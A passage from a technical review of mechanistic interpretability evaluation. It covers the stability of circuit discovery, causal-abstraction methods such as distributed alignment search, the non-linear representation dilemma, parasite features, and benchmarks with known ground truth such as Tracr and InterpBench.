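Part of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers patched edges in GPT-2 small without approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. EAP's estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Small differences in score can produce different circuits when a cut-off determines which edges to keep.

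The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet both circuits disagreed with the model on roughly a fifth of inputs. The corresponding IOI results are less informative because those circuits, which had only 3 to 12 edges, disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs.

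Méloux and colleagues do not treat instability as proof of non-identifiability. Limited data and approximation error also make circuits vary, and better methods could reduce both.

### Do different-looking circuits compute different things?

If two circuits differ only in which of several equivalent edges they include, the difference may be harmless. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. Using ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three runs per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control.

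The circuits appeared to specialise. In the four larger models, rare words had slightly larger circuits than common words, and circuits from the same band overlapped a little more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. A researcher who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model uses a separate mechanism for rare words.

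To check whether the edges found in only one band were specialised, the researchers added them to the edges shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. Specialised edges should have helped mainly their own band, but the average gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain on that band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

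Such a test is convincing only if it can detect real specialisation. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the test detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, the circuits again looked different but transferred well.

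These results make the variance findings less worrying, since many of the edges that change between runs may be interchangeable. But accuracy alone cannot show that two circuits use the same steps, because two different copying algorithms could both work on every band. The researchers also swapped activations between bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94 per cent of the time. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the answer may already be present, so they provide less evidence about how the model reached it.

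Bayat Makou and colleagues also found two ways a poor circuit can get a good score. First, many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, including edges the discovery method rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points. Second, a method can score well overall even if its small circuits are poor. When EAP-IG had to use as few edges as ACDC in that model, about 3 per cent of the total, its circuits were right 2 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for ACDC's. EAP-IG did best on average on MIB, which gives very little weight to circuits this small.

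### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that describes how a model does a task should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

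For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of the model's parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Consistency was the average share of an example's circuit that fell within the task's circuit. Specificity was the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

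| Results with EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity (extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits were consistent but barely specific, while the neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. A second discovery method, RelP, gave the same pattern. In Llama-3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. At the coarse level, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with only 0.23 for the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task.

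Removing whole MLP blocks unsurprisingly harms almost any task. Li and Subramani's circuits are sets of components, without a separate choice of connections. If two tasks used the same blocks through different connections, or used different information inside them, this design would not detect it. The result still shows that necessity is weak evidence for a task-specific mechanism, since a component can be necessary for one task because it is necessary for all of them.

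### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any case where an interpretability method finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. A network with random weights is a convenient test case.

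The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. One set read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A third test, predicting the location of places from their names, was more favourable to the trained model. Much of the geographical information was already in the numerical codes that the model assigns to words before its first layer, but the final layers added to it.

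These experiments show how misleading a comparison with guessing can be, but they did not involve circuits. For circuits, the paper relies on earlier work, including exhaustive searches that found many incompatible explanations of toy networks, even those with random weights.

### What the proposed remedies would repair

The first proposal is to test each finding against an explicit alternative, such as a network with random weights. A researcher runs the same method on N randomised networks, counts the number k that score at least as well as the real one, and calculates

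p = (1 + k) / (N + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can take fairly little compute. It would catch "dead salmons", explanations that score as well on randomised networks as on the trained one. But it can't distinguish between two circuits in the same trained network, so it would not break the tie between {A} and {B} or correct a misranked pair.

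Reporting uncertainty would address a different failure, in which the circuit depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Neither practice makes a circuit identifiable, because {A} and {B} remain tied however much data there is. In that case, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the researcher should report all the circuits that fit. Narrowing them down requires a richer set of interventions.

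Circuits are more consistent when compared at the coarser level of components instead of neurons, but Li and Subramani's evidence suggests that they are also less specific. In their preliminary test in one model, sparse autoencoder features gave results close to those for neurons, so they did not avoid this trade-off. Some inconsistency may arise because a model solves different examples of one task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes sorting examples into groups that seem to share a mechanism and finding a circuit for each group. If the examples in each group do share a mechanism, this would stop a method from averaging several mechanisms into one circuit.

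None of these proposals removes context distortion. A researcher can check whether a ranking holds under a different ablation or metric, but agreement does not guarantee that the ranking is correct. Geng and colleagues found 4,373 comparisons among circuits from the four discovery methods in which the circuit with the worse answers scored higher on all three of their faithfulness metrics. Isolating a circuit without disturbing the inputs it depends on remains an open problem.

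## Where in a network is a given variable stored?

Circuit discovery first selects components of the network, and researchers then work out what those components compute. The opposite approach, which Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where", starts from a proposed algorithm and searches the activations for each of its variables. The algorithm predicts an output for every swap of activations, so a wrong hypothesis is easier to catch. But a variable may be spread over many neurons, so the search has to transform the activations first. If the allowed transformations are flexible enough, the search will find almost any variable in almost any network.

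### Swapping a variable in an algorithm and in a network

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing its counterpart in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects it first computes the partial sum S = a + b and then adds c. She can test this with an interchange intervention, in which she replaces the value of S in the algorithm with its value from another input, and uses activation patching to make the same replacement in the part of the network that she thinks stores S.

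Let the original input be (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual input be (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, S is 3 for the original input and 9 for the counterfactual input. Setting S to 9 while c stays at 3 changes the output from 6 to 12. The researcher then patches the suspected location in the network and reads the output.

| Output after the swap | What the location probably holds |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the sum |
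| 12 | a + b |
| 13 | b + c |
| 16 | The whole answer |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match on 87 of 100 pairs, the IIA is 87 per cent.

Even a perfect IIA does not prove that a location stores the sum of a and b, because a location that holds the two numbers separately would also give 12. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) describes a similar case in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. One location had a perfect IIA for the relation between the two words (a dog is a mammal, for example), but it contained separate representations of the words. A second network, which decided whether (w = x) = (y = z), did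 store the two equalities, and the researchers could not break these down into the individual inputs.

Matching an algorithm's outputs does not determine where a network stores each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating them requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

### Distributed alignment search

Early searches assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail with a network that computes AND using two hidden neurons:

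h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. On the original input (0, 1), the neurons h₁ and h₂ are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". On the counterfactual (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is "true". Replacing the first input's value in the algorithm gives 1 AND 1, which is true. But replacing h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output is still "false".

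The variable is stored across both neurons, because the two formulas rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). She can then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for a real network:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions, k.
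2. She runs the network on both inputs and multiplies each activation vector by a matrix R, which rotates the axes without stretching them.
3. She replaces the first k coordinates of the original's vector with the counterfactual's, reverses the rotation and lets the network finish.
4. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely. The network's own weights do not change.

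She then measures IIA on new pairs. DAS is therefore activation patching in a learned coordinate system, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it. Boundless DAS, a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions the variable needs. On the equality task, DAS reached an IIA of 100%.

A probe provides weaker evidence because it only reads a variable from the activations. Suppose the adding network had a spare unit that stored a + b but had no outgoing connections. A probe would read the partial sum perfectly from that unit, but swapping the unit's value would leave the output at 6.

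### Changing one fact about a city

A language model may store the continent, country and language of Paris in overlapping directions. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can locate one such attribute and change it without changing the others. Suppose a method proposes a subspace for the continent. The experimenter records the activation in that subspace when the model processes "Tokyo is a large city", then inserts it when the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should become "Asia". If she makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

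The Cause score is the share of prompts of the first kind on which the answer changes correctly, and the Isolate score is the share of the second kind on which it stays the same. The final score is their average. A method that swaps nothing gets about 0 per cent on Cause and 100 per cent on Isolate, and one that swaps everything about the city gets roughly the reverse. Both average about 50 per cent, so a useful method has to score higher than that.

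RAVEL covers 3,552 cities, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. One version of the test uses entities absent from the training data, and another uses new prompt wordings. A perfect score may be impossible because some attributes depend on others. For example, the model may be unable to represent Paris as being in Japan but still in Europe. Huang and colleagues would treat such a failure as information about how the model organises its knowledge. In their comparison on Llama-2 7B, the best method was a version of DAS trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the rest.

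### Scores on MIB's variable track

The variable track of MIB, the benchmark described above for circuits, includes part of RAVEL and adds variables from other tasks. Entrants submit a featurizer, which is an invertible transformation of the activations, and specify which transformed dimensions hold the variable. One variable is the carried digit in addition. To test it, the model reads 17 + 25, but the chosen dimensions are set to their values from a counterfactual input, 30 + 47, which has no carry. If this swap removes only the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

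For multiple-choice questions, the track separates the position of the right answer from its letter. Suppose the original question's options are labelled A to D, and the counterfactual's right answer is X, the second of four options labelled W to Z. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should produce "B", and swapping in its letter should produce "X".

The table gives the scores Arad and colleagues report for Llama-3.1 8B. Each score is the average IIA across layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows are entries to the 2025 shared task.

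| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
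| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with tanh | – | – | 53 (65) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with an MLP | 95 (100) | 81 (94) | – | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. For principal components, neurons and SAE features, training selects a subset of existing units. DAS can instead shape its directions to fit the algorithm, so its lead over the other baselines is unsurprising.

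The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since both use the same selection procedure. SAE features had a lower average than neurons for all six variables. Mueller and colleagues had already found that SAE features almost never did better on average, whatever the variable or model. They used publicly available SAEs that weren't trained for these tasks. SAEs also rebuild activations imperfectly, so a swap can introduce errors that a rotation would not.

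A high score in the best layer can mean little. Swapping the whole vector scores 100 per cent for the answer letter, probably because in some layer the activation at that position contains little else that matters. Answer position is a better test, because DAS outscores swapping the whole vector by 91 per cent to 68, even with each in its best layer.

The main failure is in locating the carried digit in addition problems. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of it in Llama-3.1, and their results for Gemma-2 were at chance. The models may add without a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

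One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the variable track of the shared task with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which squashes numbers into the range −1 to 1. The other also adds a small MLP. Both raised the average for country from 58 to 70, but the gains on multiple-choice questions were small, and the tanh version did not improve on DAS for the carry. The MLP is used only during training, so some of its gain may come from learning a better linear map rather than from finding variables stored non-linearly. Arad and colleagues want further checks that such featurizers find variables the model uses.

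### How a flexible map can align anything

The reason for this caution is a theorem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
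3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The adding network roughly illustrates the argument. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and write a + b in one coordinate, even if the network never computes that sum. The swap then combines a + b = 9 from the counterfactual with the remaining coordinates of the original. If no real input produces this combination, the inverse map can turn it into any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 12, even though only the map computes the partial sum.

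The second and third assumptions are the strongest. The team proved that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

A proof that such a map exists does not show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested this by replacing the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network and trying to align Pythia language models with a simple IOI algorithm, whose only variable is whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. It also worked, though less accurately, for fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training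 steps, but a map with eight layers had a near-perfect IIA throughout the model's training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Flexible maps sometimes failed. On the equality task, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent for an algorithm that only stores the first input. The team attributes this to a map with too little capacity. On IOI, a map trained on one set of names had a low IIA on another. The maps did work on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem.

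### Is a linear map safe?

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, though this would miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Small recurrent networks have such variables, but in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of none in a pretrained large language model. Results with linear maps also tracked what the Pythia models could do, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason.

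Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

A rotation can join the two, as this example with invented numbers shows. Let n be the activation along the verb direction, where the model chooses a plural verb if n is above 0, and let g be the activation of the spare neuron. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n = −1 for each, while g = −3 for the man and 3 for the woman. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates n + g and n − g (ignoring scale), which are −4 and 2 for the man, and 2 and −4 for the woman. Swapping the woman's first coordinate into the man's sentence gives 2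 and 2, which converts back to n = 2 and g = 0. The model now chooses a plural verb, as if gender controlled grammatical number, although neither sentence would normally produce one.

The researchers call this a parasite feature. They found one for this nonsensical gender rule in Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two dimensions. The same kind of map also let them control the carried digit in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed. In both cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

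Ablation gave further evidence that the carry feature was a parasite. Removing its two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1. The small drop doesn't prove this, because other components may have compensated for the loss. It also doesn't rule out a real carry variable stored non-linearly.

The dispute about such cases dates to 2024, when Makelov and colleagues described illusions that combine a direction the output ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions does not by itself make a result false. *Parasite Features* instead relies on whether the two directions are causally unrelated. This is clear from English grammar for gender and verb number, but much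 harder to establish for the carry.

Researchers can also use outside knowledge to restrict the map. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that linguistic theory can supply testable constraints that researchers state in advance. Such constraints would exclude the gender rule but not the carry, which is a sensible hypothesis about addition.

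Testing on new names or cities would detect a map that has memorised its training examples. It might not detect a parasite, because a direction that separates male from female subjects can also work for new nouns. A convincing result therefore needs to show that the map generalises, that it fails on a network with random weights, and that removing the supposed variable harms performance on the task.

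### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

All these methods need someone to propose the right algorithm, but Sun and Toneva's test for whether two networks share a mechanism does not. For each network, they create variants by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation converts one set of activations into the other.

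If the two networks share a mechanism, the network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times that the network's own variant is closer, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

For example, 12 wins in 10 rounds (20 comparisons) give a congruity of 0.8, and 20 wins give 0. A score near 1 is inconclusive, because it could also arise if one network always won its comparison and the other always lost.

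Sun and Toneva first tested the method on 600 small transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Each used one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so it also detected partial similarity.

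On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier manual work had also found similar circuits within each family and different ones across families. If the result holds more widely, researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. But Sun and Toneva do not know why two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

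Researchers can use the method without stating the algorithm, but they still have to find the circuit so that they know which components are safe to alter. On IOI, Sun and Toneva used circuits that others had found, so any errors in those circuits carry over to their results. Their definition of a shared mechanism also depends on which maps between networks and algorithms they allow. If they allowed every map, then under the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, any network that solves a task would count as implementing any algorithm for it, and all such networks would be equivalent.

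## How are methods tested on networks whose mechanism is known?

Most research on language models, like Sun and Toneva's, has to use circuits that earlier researchers found, and these are unreliable ground truth for testing methods. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched the components of GPT-2 small one at a time on 10,000 IOI sentences. Some components outside the published circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Patching the first MLP layer, which the published circuit doesn't classify, changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

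Ordinary training doesn't produce a description of the mechanism a network learns. To get a reliable description to test methods against, researchers have to fix at least part of the mechanism in advance, either by writing the weights themselves or by constraining the training.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that treat each position in the text separately become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. Each head selects which positions to read, then averages the values there.

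One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. Set a variable, is_x, to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x" it gives these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
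| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr represents it as a graph and lists the values that each variable can take. It converts each operation into an MLP or attention block from a hand-written library, then assigns the blocks to layers so that each runs only after its inputs are ready. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

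The counting model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the answer, which is a fraction. The first attention layer does nothing, because the program's first step needs an MLP. The first MLP writes is_x, the second attention layer writes the answer, and the final MLP does nothing. The true circuit is one MLP and one attention head, so a discovery method that returns any other circuit is wrong.

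Compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Most are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, so there is no superposition. A researcher could read the algorithm off the residual stream without any special method. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by learning a linear projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position. The compiled model's known mechanism no longer exactly described how the compressed model worked.

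### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train networks to follow a known circuit. They built on interchange intervention training, a 2022 method that reverses the logic of DAS. Researchers first choose which component should hold each variable, then make the same swap in the algorithm and the network, and adjust the weights until the outputs agree.

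However, training never intervenes on components that have no role in the algorithm, so these components can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and a network adds up three components with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first is meant to be in the circuit. With x = 1, the output is 5. Replacing the first component's value with its value from x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the algorithm's output for x = 4. But replacing only the second component's value with its value from x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should have stayed at 5.

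Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes the loophole by also patching a component outside the circuit and penalising the network if this makes the output wrong. A third loss term rewards correct answers when nothing is patched.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. One performs a simplified version of IOI, and the other 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs, for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam by keywords. The tasks are less varied than one might expect from 86 models, because many of the later programs just apply a function such as squaring to each number separately, which takes a single lookup. Gupta and colleagues ranked discovery methods on only 16 of the models.

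They checked realism in two ways. For the counting task, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that of an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the Tracr one. They also ran ACDC at various thresholds, ablated the components it rejected, and recorded the accuracy that remained. The average correlation between these accuracies and those of ordinary networks, over five tasks, was 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr. SIIT networks were therefore more realistic than compiled ones on both checks, but this doesn't show that they resemble a large language model.

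InterpBench's circuits are also less certain than Tracr's. When Gupta and colleagues patched components outside the circuit, or replaced them with their averages, the output hardly ever changed, but zeroing them sometimes had a large effect. In a task that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the answer 75 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. Simultaneously replacing everything outside the circuit with averages left accuracy between 63 and 100 per cent on the 14 classification tasks. These findings are a reason for caution about the misranking results on InterpBench, which depend on these circuits being the real mechanism.

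### Which discovery methods found the circuits?

Gupta and colleagues scored five methods on how well they separated the edges in the known circuit from the rest. ACDC did best overall. The table compares it with the others. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components or edges. The last column estimates the chance that ACDC's score on a random task is higher than the other method's score on a random task, so 0.5 means no difference.

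| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

Earlier tests, mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. In this test, ACDC was clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks components, but only very slightly better than the version that masks edges. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference across 16 tasks does not show that the two methods are equally good.

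EAP's poor result may be partly an artefact of the benchmark. The SIIT networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until every swap in the validation data gave the right output. A method that relies on gradients would be at a disadvantage in such a network. However, EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well.

### Networks with more than one job

Each InterpBench model does a single task, whereas a component of a language model may be used for many. In 2024, one of the benchmark's creators and a colleague tried to train several known circuits into one transformer. They used four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more left brackets than right, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has appeared before. A token at the start of the input specified the task. The circuits had separate attention heads but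 shared MLPs, which the researchers hoped would make single neurons serve unrelated functions.

The two researchers also changed the strictness penalty. If they patched only one unused component at a time, two such components might compensate for each other, so they patched a random subset together, averaging half of the unused components. InterpBench adopted this change for the 69 models added later.

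The pair released the combined models but ran out of time to check whether individual neurons really served several functions. They had hoped to use the models to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They foresaw that if an SAE failed to find the expected features, the result would be hard to interpret, because the SAE might be flawed or the training might not have produced the intended structure.

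In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity by designing the architecture so that the true parts of every MLP output are known. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can fire at each position, and each of those adds a fixed vector to the output.

Researchers used one layer to compare an SAE, which rebuilds the layer's output from that same output, with a transcoder, which predicts the output from the layer's input. Both had dictionaries of exactly the right size. For each neuron's true output vector, the researchers found the closest dictionary vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher when they varied the number of active entries and how those entries were selected,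 so its advantage does not depend on having exactly the same form as the layer.

This answer key lists the network's parts but not which of them carry out a given task, so Korznikov and colleagues still had to search for circuits by ablation. The design also doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. To test whether neurons do, they had a language model describe 100 neurons and then use each description to predict when the neuron would fire. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary transformer with the same prediction error and 50 per cent for guessing.

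### Casper's challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two challenges with secret answers. He wrote two programs that label inputs as 0 or 1, trained a small network on each program's labels, and asked solvers to recover the programs and explain the networks. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted tasks that solvers could not have cherry-picked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second with reservations.

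The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Its label was 1 if the image was very close to or very far from a particular picture of a "1", and 0 if in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that detected the picture, 31 that detected its negative and 121 that did nothing. Their rule matched 96.2 per cent of the network's labels. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, though he regretted publishing the picture as a hint, because one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network.

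The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112. The secret program added and subtracted points according to three inequalities, such as x² < 200√y, and a remainder after division by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the program, and argued that the network had never learned it but had memorised the pattern of labels in compressed form. They proposed that two directions in the residual stream each act as a filter, and that the MLP computes roughly an AND of the two. They tested this with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Accuracy fell only from 98.6 to 94.1 per cent. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

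*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, posted on the forum LessWrong that July, argues against the earlier account that the network does have a coherent algorithm. If the labels are laid out as a grid, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 0s, or 0s followed by 1s. The network supposedly learns each row's pattern and roughly where it switches. When all but four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 were set to zero, 98.7 per cent of the network's outputs stayed the same. The post notes that if this account is right and the earlier one is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing. Its author was not certain that either condition held, and later suggested that the network might combine row rules with interpolation.

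Casper's secret program could not settle this dispute, because it is the answer key for the labels, not for the network.

### Do toy problems help?

Casper took the second challenge as a warning about work on convenient examples, which he thought had encouraged the idea that networks contain neat programs, when many may just interpolate between training examples. He argued that toy problems, cherry-picked tasks and a lack of scalability had made the field relatively unproductive, and that future challenges should not use toy problems. His next competition asked people to find hidden triggers planted in image classifiers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard the missing program as a loss, since they wanted to know what the network was doing and did not expect the program to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour.

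A commenter on Casper's retrospective defended toy problems because they need few resources, are accessible, and can isolate one difficulty at a time. New methods often work badly at first, and a standard set of small problems could show which deserve more investment. Researchers could then test those on larger models and discard the ones that fail. InterpBench supports this view, since it found a difference between two methods that earlier tests had not. But Casper's objection still applies if researchers never test the methods on larger models.

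A method can fail to find the circuits in InterpBench for reasons peculiar to the test networks, such as their small gradients. Gupta and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that a method that fails there will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. The SAE's poor recovery of the dictionary vectors in the sparse transformer is harder to attribute to the test network, because every output there really is a sum of a few of those vectors, just as an SAE assumes.

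A method's success on these networks is weaker evidence than its failure. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, and even the more realistic SIIT networks lack some of the structure that makes language models difficult to interpret, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. SIIT penalises spare components for influencing the output, so a method could do well on InterpBench without having to handle backup heads.

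## Can activations be split into meaningful features, and do the scores show it?

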